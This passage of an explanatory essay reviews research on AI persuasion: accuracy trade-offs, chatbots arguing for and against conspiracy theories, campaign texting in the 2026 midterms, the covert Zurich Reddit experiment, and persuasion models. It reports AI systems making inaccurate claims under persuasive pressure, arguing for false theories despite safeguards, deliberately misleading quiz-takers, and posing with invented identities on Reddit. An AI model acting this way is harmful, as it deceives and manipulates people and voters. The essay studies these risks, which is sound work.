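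When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount in both experiments that tested it. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it 3.5 points more persuasive but reduced its accuracy by 12.5 points. The reward model reduced open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a persuader with the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would move people by 15.9 points on average. They estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

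The false claims may be a by-product of this pressure rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply 25 supporting facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Stafford likens this to "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense, meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

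The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy can be avoided. Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The provider's training and the deployer's instructions therefore strongly affect how much of what people hear is true.

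Listeners put little pressure on their persuaders to be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. Participants could not look anything up and had no particular reason to be suspicious, but the same would be true of many voters reading a text message on the bus.

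### When the same AI argues for both sides

In 2024, the first famous study of AI and false beliefs found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and that the reduction remained two months later (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). Many researchers had thought that such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence. But the AI argued only against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it succeeded because its claims were true or because it was good at arguing.

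Costello and colleagues tested this by having the same models argue both sides. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, so average belief started close to the middle of the 0 to 100 scale. The first three experiments, published in January 2026, had 2,724 participants and used GPT-4o. A fourth experiment with newer models followed. The table shows how far average belief moved.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
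|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, it was about as effective at raising people's belief in a theory as at lowering it. Its standard safeguards made almost no difference, because with them in place it still complied with 97% of requests to argue for the theory. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found about 91% of them false, so on average the truth had no clear advantage.

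When the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, its effect when arguing for the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its effect when arguing against them barely changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model started gathering accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as before. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

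Accurate claims can still mislead. GPT-4o still raised belief a little when it had to be accurate, by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context. This is like telling the café owner about the 5% drop in takings but not the recovery. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors.

The experiments also found two advantages for truth that don't show up in the averages. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, people were also much more willing to repeat the truth in public. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for it, the share who would post in support rose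 by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. However, the posts were only mock-ups that nobody published.

Knowledge seems to protect people from false claims more than an ability to spot bad arguments does. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. That gap overstates truth's advantage, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right. Compared with them, people were 12.2 points more accurate when Claude was truthful and 15.1 points less accurate when it was deceptive. That amounts to correcting about four in ten of the answers people would have got wrong and spoiling about one in five of those they would have got right.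 Truth does have an edge on this measure, but perhaps only because people who know an answer are harder to talk out of it.

Experiments on harder questions support that explanation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used science and logic puzzles that students answered correctly only about half the time. In the first experiment, when the AI disagreed with students about a puzzle they were unsure of, it persuaded them 76% of the time if it was right and 82% if it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Across four experiments, the AI was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong only if people were already very confident of their answer.

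### Do people stop trusting an AI that misleads them?

Stafford accepts that campaigns may compete to find, twist or invent facts, but expects that if models spread lies, people will trust them less and the models will lose their power to persuade. Books full of lies have existed for centuries without making readers believe everything in print.

Claude's influence faded during the quiz, which is some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues found that once Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz-taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time from then on, down from 72.6%.

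But these people could tell that Claude was unreliable only because they already knew the answer. Jones and colleagues tested people who didn't. An AI adviser discussed several puzzles with each participant, and it was always wrong for some participants and always right for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong AI went on to persuade them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the right one. Without that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, which was not a reliable difference.

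Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, students saw the AI give four wrong answers in a row, and it still persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer to a fifth question, one they had been unsure about. The researchers had told the AI to mislead the students, but the students rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for its errors.

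Rivals can supply some of the missing feedback, since an election campaign usually has an opponent with a strong motive to expose false claims. Corrections can be very effective. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, reached everyone and addressed the specific claims each person had heard. An opponent who can't see a campaign's private text conversations doesn't know which claims to correct.

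Experience is often too slow to help. If the café owner votes because of a false claim about shop takings, she may have to wait eighteen months to see whether her takings recover, and even then she won't know what they would have been without the charge.

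## Has AI persuasion changed elections or public opinion so far?

Nobody has shown that AI conversations have decided an election or shifted a country's opinion on an issue. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a meeting researchers held days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Bode and Groome write that fundamental questions remain about how effective the technology is.

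Few voters have a conversation like the ones that moved people 13 points in the laboratory, and most of the effect fades. If every voter were moved that much, many elections would probably turn out differently.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Four numbers determine how far a persuader moves opinion:

total shift = people reached × share who reply × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

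Tadepalli, drawing on CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reports that 1.7% of the voters one midterm campaign targeted replied to its chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get replies from 1,700. If each of those 1,700 moved 12.9 points and no one else moved, the average shift across all 100,000 would be 0.22 points. If each person's shift then decayed to 1.9 points, the average would fall to 0.03. The 12.9 and 1.9 figures come from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

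The table compares this campaign with two other cases. The first replaces the 12.9 with 3.9, the number of points by which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters towards Kamala Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The second is a hypothetical case in which voters consult an assistant that shifts them slightly.

| Case | Share who talk with the AI | Shift per person (points) | Average shift per voter (points) |
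|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts about a policy, straight afterwards | 1.7% | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| Campaign texts about a policy, ten months later | 1.7% | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Campaign texts about a presidential candidate, straight afterwards | 1.7% | 3.9 | 0.07 |
| Invented: voters consult an assistant | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |

The campaign figures are based on the assumptions that people who answer a text are as easy to persuade as paid participants and that they give the chatbot as much time. The second assumption is generous, since Tadepalli reports that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the chatbot persuaded only those 170 to 340 people, the immediate average would be between 0.02 and 0.04 points. But the calculation leaves out any effect from people who read the first text without answering, or who repeat an argument to their families.

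No one has measured the one-point shift in the assistant case, and 30% is probably too high for now. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* put the share of voters who would seek information from chatbots at 15%, which would halve the result to 0.15 points. Still, the comparison shows that an assistant with a small effect on each person can have as much total influence as a much more persuasive source that almost everyone ignores, because the assistant reaches more people.

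Small average effects can matter in close races. In the experiment with Harris and Trump, 4% of participants said afterwards they would vote differently. Among 1,700 people, that would be 68 voters. If all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 136 votes, which might decide a town council race but few races for Congress.

### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to answer the same questions again. Of the participants in the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 did so, a median of ten months after their conversations.

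| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, about a seventh of AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and roughly a third of participants didn't take part. Those who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, so the dropouts probably don't explain the difference.

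The effect on donations may not have lasted. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

Much of the decline in persuasive effects may happen early. In the first 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video both fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5 within five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues used a different measure, so the two results can't be combined to trace the decline over time.

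Fading matters less to a campaign than to a lobby, because a campaign only needs the effect to last until polling day. If it sends its texts in the final week, the 0.22 in the example is a better estimate than the 0.03. A lobby that wants to permanently change what the public thinks about road charges would have to keep talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, add to it, or bore people.

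### AI canvassers in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns had a chance to use conversational AI on real voters in the midterms. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains how one company, Convos, does this. A campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and event details. The AI agent sends each voter a short opening text, then uses this material to answer any replies. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose in the opening text that the sender is an AI.

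Such an agent can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than most campaigns' volunteers could. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". He used it anyway, hoping more voters would feel his campaign had listened to them.

Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, Defend Our Courts used a Convos assistant to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, urging them to support Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone texted would have been about 0.12 points.

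Companies that sell the service give higher figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a vendor puts the reply rate at 5–10% and says 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. At a 10% reply rate, the hypothetical campaign would move its list by 1.3 points before the effect faded at all, if every reply led to a full conversation. But NPR also reports a case in which 2.5 million texts led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Part of this gap could come from counting texts in one case and people in the other, since a campaign may text the same voter several times. The vendor also has a reason to quote its best results.

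Reply rates don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. To find out, a campaign would have to not contact a random part of its list and compare the two groups afterwards. Such a small average effect is hard to detect this way. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey would need roughly 200,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.22 points. A campaign could therefore be persuading some voters without either it or its opponents being able to tell.

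Campaigns also want to learn about voters from these conversations. NPR reports that the bots record what each voter wants from their representatives so that the campaign can use it in later messages. If a café owner texts back that the road charge would ruin her, the campaign can address that in next week's leaflet, whether or not the chatbot changes her mind.

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans used Aaru, a service that simulates voters with AI agents. Campaigns can poll these agents about a candidate or test advertisements on them instead of real voters, which is faster and cheaper than polling real people. If the simulations are accurate, they could make ordinary campaigning more persuasive without any voter interacting with an AI, and counting chatbot replies would not capture that effect.

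### The price of attention

A campaign has to get someone's attention before it can persuade them, and Simon expects that difficulty to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. The limit applies to good causes too. A health service with a chatbot that could persuade smokers to quit would still need to get them to talk to it.

Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on this. They split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most experiments measure only the second because researchers pay people to do the first. They then estimated what it costs to persuade one voter. Their answer was $100 for an ordinary advertisement and between $48 and $74 for a chatbot. (Simon gives the chatbot range from the later published version as $48 to $75.)

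The estimate for advertisements works like this:

1. Showing an advertisement that viewers can't skip on YouTube costs about 5 cents a time, at the prices campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election.
2. In the experiment, the teacher's video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later.
3. Real viewers pay less attention than participants who have to watch, so the team assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of the experimental effect in real life. That is 0.05 points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views.
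4. Two thousand views at 5 cents each cost $100.

To estimate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with one. Each conversation cost $3.68, including computing. When they also offered people $1 to take part, the cost fell to $2.64. Recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays people to complete surveys, cost $2.39 per conversation. The team assumed that each conversation had the full 5-point effect, or one extra supporter for every 20 conversations, which gives costs of $74, $53 and $48 per extra supporter.

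The researchers counted only 1% of the advertisement's effect but all of the chatbot's. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they had asked how well such experiments predict real campaigns. The median estimate was 14%, which would put the advertisement's cost at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot's. Applying the same 14% to chatbots would raise their cost to between about $340 and $530.

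It isn't clear which version is right. People who choose to start a conversation are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to begin, so the discount for chatbots may need to be smaller. But Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific's volunteers did. Newer models are also more persuasive than the one in this experiment, which would lower the cost per voter. And the estimate counts people as "persuaded voters" if they came to support in-state tuition, which is easier to achieve than changing their vote. The estimate can't establish that AI is the cheaper way to win votes.

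The recruitment figures may be more useful than the prices. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 0.9% (73 people) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, a rate almost the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, if every conversation were as effective as those in the experiment. Prolific could supply far fewer people, because it has only about 110,000 active users in the US.

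Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. They note that online messages vary far more in audience size than in persuasiveness, so a mediocre message with a huge audience can easily have more influence than an excellent one with a small audience. Platforms may also make it harder for AI systems to reach people by requiring proof that a human runs each account.

Scarce attention limits persuaders who have to interrupt people much more than it limits an assistant that people already open several times a day. This is why the invented case in the table does better than the campaign.

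### Did $187 million of AI advertisements achieve anything?

The most visible use of AI in the 2026 midterms was making advertisements. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI material.

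Tadepalli uses these advertisements to argue that AI persuasion has had no visible effect. If it worked, the side that used it most should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed, so Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, they lost heavily, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns admitted the advertisements weren't very effective.

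This is decent evidence against a huge effect, since it would be strange if AI had moved millions of people towards the Republicans and the party still finished four points below its polls. But it can't rule out smaller effects. Polls go wrong for many reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will turn out or reaching too few supporters of one party, and a shift of 0.2 points in either direction would be undetectable within a four-point error. Comparing polls with results would also miss the effect of an advertisement that persuaded people in August, because the September polls would already reflect it.

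A Democrat could use the same weak reasoning to credit AI for the result, since candidates such as Parsi used AI texting and their party beat its polls.

More importantly, viewers can't ask an AI-made advertisement questions or raise objections, whereas AI's advantage in the experiments came from long, fast replies in a live exchange. The $187 million paid for promoting the advertisements, and promoting ads made by a film crew would cost money too. So the midterms provide little evidence about whether a conversation with an AI can win votes.

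Making advertisements with AI may even hurt a campaign. The research foundation of the AAPC, an association of political consultants, added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake campaign videos. Voters distrusted videos with a disclaimer significantly more, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. That gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59% of campaign professionals were at least somewhat worried about a backlash from voters, but only 12% said they always disclose using AI in material for voters.

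The record before 2026 also favours the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025) found in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the effects of the "misinformation apocalypse" prominent commentators had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

Three American presidential candidates that year, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania used an AI to telephone voters. According to a report from the Social Science Research Council, all of them got wide media coverage and none of them won. Their defeats are weak evidence about whether the AI helped, because candidates who are far behind have the most reason to try something unproven.

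### Covert influence and the Reddit experiment

A government or company that hides its role can join conversations people are already having, without having to persuade them to respond to a campaign. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) uncovered a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts. The accounts posed as conservatives and attacked particular Republicans in primary elections and Democrats in general elections.

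There is little sign that such networks change minds. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report, in 2024, rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2 out of 6. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. Tadepalli also doubts that a more recent network changed anyone's mind. In that network, hundreds of fake accounts argued that the US should let the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China.

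These failures are a biased sample, because the operations that investigators find are probably clumsier than the ones they miss. OpenAI can only watch for misuse of its own models, so its reports wouldn't include an operation that runs an open model on its own computers. The methods are also changing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public, which the experiments suggest is much more persuasive than posting slogans.

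The best evidence that covert AI can persuade people outside a survey comes from a University of Zurich experiment that came to light in 2025. The researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts, which ran on GPT-4o, changed people's minds more often than about 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote for this kind of debate, the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

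The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the deception makes it a better guide to real misuse, because a malicious persuader would lie too. That is a fair point, and no ethics committee would knowingly approve a better test of such misuse. But because the AI invented life stories, the experiment can't show how much of its persuasiveness came from good arguments and how much came from sympathy. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, inventing a trauma to win an argument is manipulation, even if the rest of the argument is good.

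The experiment also barely tested whether AI comments can get people's attention. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want somebody to challenge their views, and they read the replies. Someone who comes across a stranger's comment under a news story is much less likely to read it, let alone reconsider their view. And the forum records only whether users say a comment changed their mind, so nobody knows how many still held the new view a month later.

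Still, the people whom the AI persuaded thought they were talking with a human. If the Zurich team had not disclosed its experiment, its accounts might have looked like unusually successful members of the forum. This limits what we can conclude from the lack of visible AI persuasion. A good operation could leave conversations that look ordinary, without the hundreds of ignored posts that a crude one leaves behind.

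The most effective uses of AI in 2026 may come to light only later, as some methods of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign did. The campaign loudly rejected data-driven campaigning, but *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) recalls that it relied heavily on digital advertising and on social media data that it exploited with the firm Cambridge Analytica. Secret methods aren't necessarily powerful, though. Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using personal data to target voters, but when researchers gave AI persuaders personal data in 2025, it added less to their persuasiveness than almost anything else the researchers tried.

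## Who gains when persuasion becomes cheap?

Until recently, an organisation that wanted skilled persuaders had to hire them or find volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, which comes to about £33 in wages for a 14-minute conversation. Chatbots are now more persuasive in text and far cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation, including the advertisements that brought people in.

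Large institutions might benefit most from this saving, because they already do the most persuading, or it might help groups that could never have afforded the £33. Hackenburg and colleagues describe both possibilities, but their experiments did not measure who gains.

### What large institutions already have

Big companies, political campaigns and governments spend heavily on influencing the public, often with modest results per message. AI could make the same budgets more effective and widen existing imbalances. AI beat both experts and amateurs in the experiments, so Hackenburg and colleagues think these institutions could use it to replace, not just assist, the professionals they employ for text campaigns. The institutions could then spend the saved wages on reaching more people.

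AI also lets groups with money campaign without committed volunteers. Suppose a car-park company opposes a town's road charge. It would struggle to find fifty residents willing to spend their Saturdays campaigning, but it could easily rent a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by human motivation and reasoning could come to depend on access to the best AI, so a campaign with better AI could beat a rival that has a stronger case. A shortage of willing workers has also limited disinformation and scams.

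Some advantages of being a large organization are probably smaller than they look. Personal data about voters added little to AI's persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments, although it may still help a campaign decide whom to contact. Having the best model may not matter much either, since the weakest of the four leading models in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment came close to the average. A charity with an ordinary subscription might therefore persuade people almost as well as a party with an expensive contract.

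Large institutions have a clearer advantage in learning which replies persuade people. A political party that holds thousands of conversations and surveys people afterwards could train a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies. A residents' group can't collect that much data. But reward models improved small open models much more than commercial ones, so this advantage may be modest too.

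### A skill that small groups could not afford

If capable AI persuaders are cheap and widely available, they could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In the fundraising experiment, the AI increased donations about three times as much as canvassers from a professional firm did. A charity too small to hire such a firm could now use an AI that raises money by text better than the firm's staff, at least for small gifts.

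The equalising argument holds only if the small group can use the same models as everyone else and if what it lacked before was skill. A provider could prevent equal use by making its models refuse to argue for some positions.

### Skill or reach?

AI greatly reduces the cost of a skilled persuader but does little about the cost of getting someone's attention.

Suppose that getting one voter into a conversation costs £3 and a skilled human persuader costs another £30. Replacing the human with an AI cuts the total from £33 to about £3. The table shows how many conversations two opponents in the road-charge campaign could buy. In the last column, their competition for the same voters has raised the cost of getting each voter into a conversation from £3 to £6. All the numbers are invented.

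| Budget | Human persuaders | AI persuaders | AI, with dearer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' group, £3,300 | 100 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Car-park company, £330,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 55,000 |

AI lets both the residents' group and the company hold eleven times as many conversations. The group goes from 100 to 1,100 and the company from 10,000 to 110,000, so the company's lead stays at 100 to 1, but the gap grows from 9,900 conversations to 108,900. In a national campaign, the company could use all 110,000.

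In a town with 20,000 voters, however, the company soon runs out of people to talk to. If each voter has at most one conversation with each side, the company's lead falls to about 18 to 1. Cheap persuasive skill therefore equalises a contest most when the audience is small enough for the richer side to reach everyone.

An organisation that already has people's attention, such as a local charity whose 5,000 members open its emails, doesn't need to pay £3 to reach each person. If the charity lacked only a good persuader, AI supplies one. A new group with no members can use the same AI but has hardly anyone to persuade. Large organisations such as banks and supermarkets also have a ready audience, since their customers open their apps every week.

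So far, an audience looks harder to get than persuasive skill, since only about 1% of the people texted in the Wisconsin campaign replied. Cheap persuasion is therefore likely to benefit mainly organisations that have an audience or can buy one. Some of these are small, but large institutions have most of the money for buying attention.

### How an honest study can mislead

Institutions can also pay for evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how a persuader can sway a perfectly rational audience without lying, even if the audience knows the persuader's motives. The persuader chooses what to investigate but has to report the result truthfully. The audience then updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

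"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run before trying to convince a judge. Its numbers can also describe a lobby that wants the public to back a policy. Suppose the public thinks the policy has a 30% chance of working and will back it only if the chance is at least 50%. Without new evidence, the public rejects it. If the lobby paid for a study that always found the truth, there would be a 30% chance that the public backed the policy.

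The lobby can do better with a more lenient study. If the policy works, the result is always favourable. If it doesn't work, the result is still favourable 3 times in 7. Imagine 100 policies like this one:

- 30 of them work, and all 30 get a favourable result.
- 70 don't work, but 3/7 of these, or 30, get a favourable result anyway.
- The other 40 get an unfavourable result.

Half of the 60 policies with favourable results work. A rational person who knows how lenient the study is would calculate:

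chance of working, given a favourable result = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%

This is just enough, so the public backs 60 of the 100 policies, even though it knows that only 30 of them work. (The 60% is the chance that the public as a whole backs a policy, not the share of people who support it.)

The lobby can't make the study any more lenient, because a favourable result would then leave the public below 50%. With this threshold, the chance of winning support is at most twice the policy's chance of working, so a policy with a 10% chance of working would win support at most 20% of the time. The method works because unfavourable results don't hurt the lobby. They lower the public's estimate from 30% to zero, but the public would have rejected the policy at 30% anyway.

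The public gains nothing from the study. If the public rejected all 100 policies without any evidence, it would be right about 70 of them. With the study, it correctly rejects 40, correctly backs 30 and wrongly backs 30, so it is still right about 70. A thorough study would have made it right about all 100.

Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that requiring the persuader to report the result is a strong assumption, but they give real cases that come close to meeting it. Researchers have to register drug trials in advance, and tobacco companies commission outside studies whose results they may find hard to suppress. The companies can still limit how precise those studies are.

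They also prove that a persuader who is free to hide or distort results can do no better against a rational audience, so 60% is the ceiling in this example. A lobby might do better against real people, who rarely check how lenient a study was. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could hardly tell when their persuader made inaccurate claims.

### What an opponent can do

An opponent may be able to undo the lobby's advantage. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer to the courtroom example. In the only equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own choice, the judge learns the full truth.

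Of the 100 policies, for example, the public backs 60 after the lobby's study. If an opponent then publishes a thorough second study that exposes the 30 failures among those 60, support falls to 30%.

The same reasoning applies whenever the public is still unsure. The opponent gains by revealing the truth when the public backs a policy that might fail, because the public might change its mind, and the lobby gains for the same reason when the public rejects a policy that might work. One side therefore always has a reason to publish more, until nothing is left to reveal and the public judges all 100 policies correctly.

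This is encouraging, but it only works if an opponent can investigate whatever the lobby has left vague. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that studies cost nothing and that each side can choose any study. AI makes it cheaper to analyse and explain existing evidence, but a residents' group with £3,300 still can't afford its own eighteen-month traffic trial. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition has no consistent effect on disclosure in general, because the effect depends on what evidence each side can produce.

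Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that the opponents need somewhat less freedom to choose their studies. In their example, environmental and corporate lobbyists commission independent reports to influence a politician's vote on a climate bill. Full disclosure is still the only equilibrium for a yes-or-no choice like this. A version of the result holds even if each side can only repeat one kind of study as often as it wants. But if the available studies are very limited, competition can leave the politician less informed.

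The two sides also have to disagree about what the public should learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of a court that doesn't know whether the CIA used torture to get a terrorist's confession. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence wants an acquittal, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about the CIA's methods. If both care enough about keeping those methods secret, neither reveals anything. Two parties that had both voted for a failed transport scheme might keep quiet about it for a similar reason.

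Finally, the public has to see the evidence from both sides and reason about it correctly. Private campaign texts make this less likely, because opponents can't see what they have to answer. Even in laboratory games where players see all the messages, rival senders have disclosed less than the theory predicts.

### Why a government might prefer a divided public

In these models, the public's opinion depends on evidence. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) instead asks what opinions a ruling elite would choose for the public if it could pay to change them directly. The elite might be selfish or well-meaning. In each period it wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances, and it needs the support of at least half the public. Larger shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more.

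The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next, so a large majority for one policy is a risk, even if the elite agrees with that majority today. Overturning it later would take a lot of persuasion, whereas opinion close to an even split takes little to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to 50%.

An invented example shows how cheaper persuasion affects this choice. Suppose the government and 80% of the public support a road charge. There is an even chance the government will want to abolish the charge next year, and getting its way then would be worth 500 units. Moving public opinion costs the square of the number of percentage points moved, so 10 points cost 100 units and 30 points cost 900.

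At this price, the government wouldn't overturn an 80% majority, because it would spend 900 to gain 500. Spending 100 now to lower support to 70% wouldn't be worthwhile either. If the government later wanted to abolish the charge, shifting the remaining 20 points would cost 400, leaving a gain of 100. But it would want to abolish the charge only half the time, so the average gain of 50 wouldn't cover the 100 already spent.

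Now suppose AI halves the price of persuasion. Preparing costs 50, and moving the remaining 20 points costs 200, which leaves a gain of 300 half the time. The table shows the government's average net gain from each choice.

| What the government does this year | Old price | Half price |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves support at 80% | 0 | 25 |
| Lowers support to 70% | −50 | 100 |

With cheaper persuasion, the government pays to weaken support for a policy that it currently favours.

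In the second version of the model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is now dangerous for the outgoing elite, because the rival can easily win a majority. The outgoing elite may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that the rival won't find it worthwhile to overturn. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

With the numbers above, a rival who values winning at 500 would pay to move opinion by up to about 22 points at the old price, so a 73% majority would be safe. At half the price, the rival would pay to move it by up to about 32 points, and a majority would need to reach 82% to be safe. At a fifth of the price, even unanimous support would no longer deter the rival. This helps explain why, when Kunievsky simulated the contest over a long period, the elites often kept large majorities in place if persuasion was expensive, but opinion moved back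 towards an even split if it was cheap.

Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only how close opinion is to an even split. Neighbours divided 50–50 over a road charge could still get on well. The model therefore doesn't predict more hostility between political camps, which is what many people mean by the word.

The most doubtful assumption is that changes in opinion last until someone pays to reverse them. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after ten months. If the government bought a 10-point shift and it faded at that rate, only about 1.5 points would be left ten months later. Paying for persuasion a year ahead would then mostly waste money, although schooling or years of repeated messages might have longer-lasting effects.

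The result also depends on the elite being unsure what it will want. If AI helped governments forecast their own future needs, those that expected to keep the same policy would have less reason to hedge. The model also leaves out the ways division can harm a government, such as political violence. It identifies a motive for dividing the public but includes no data showing that governments act on that motive.

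### Elections and obscure rules

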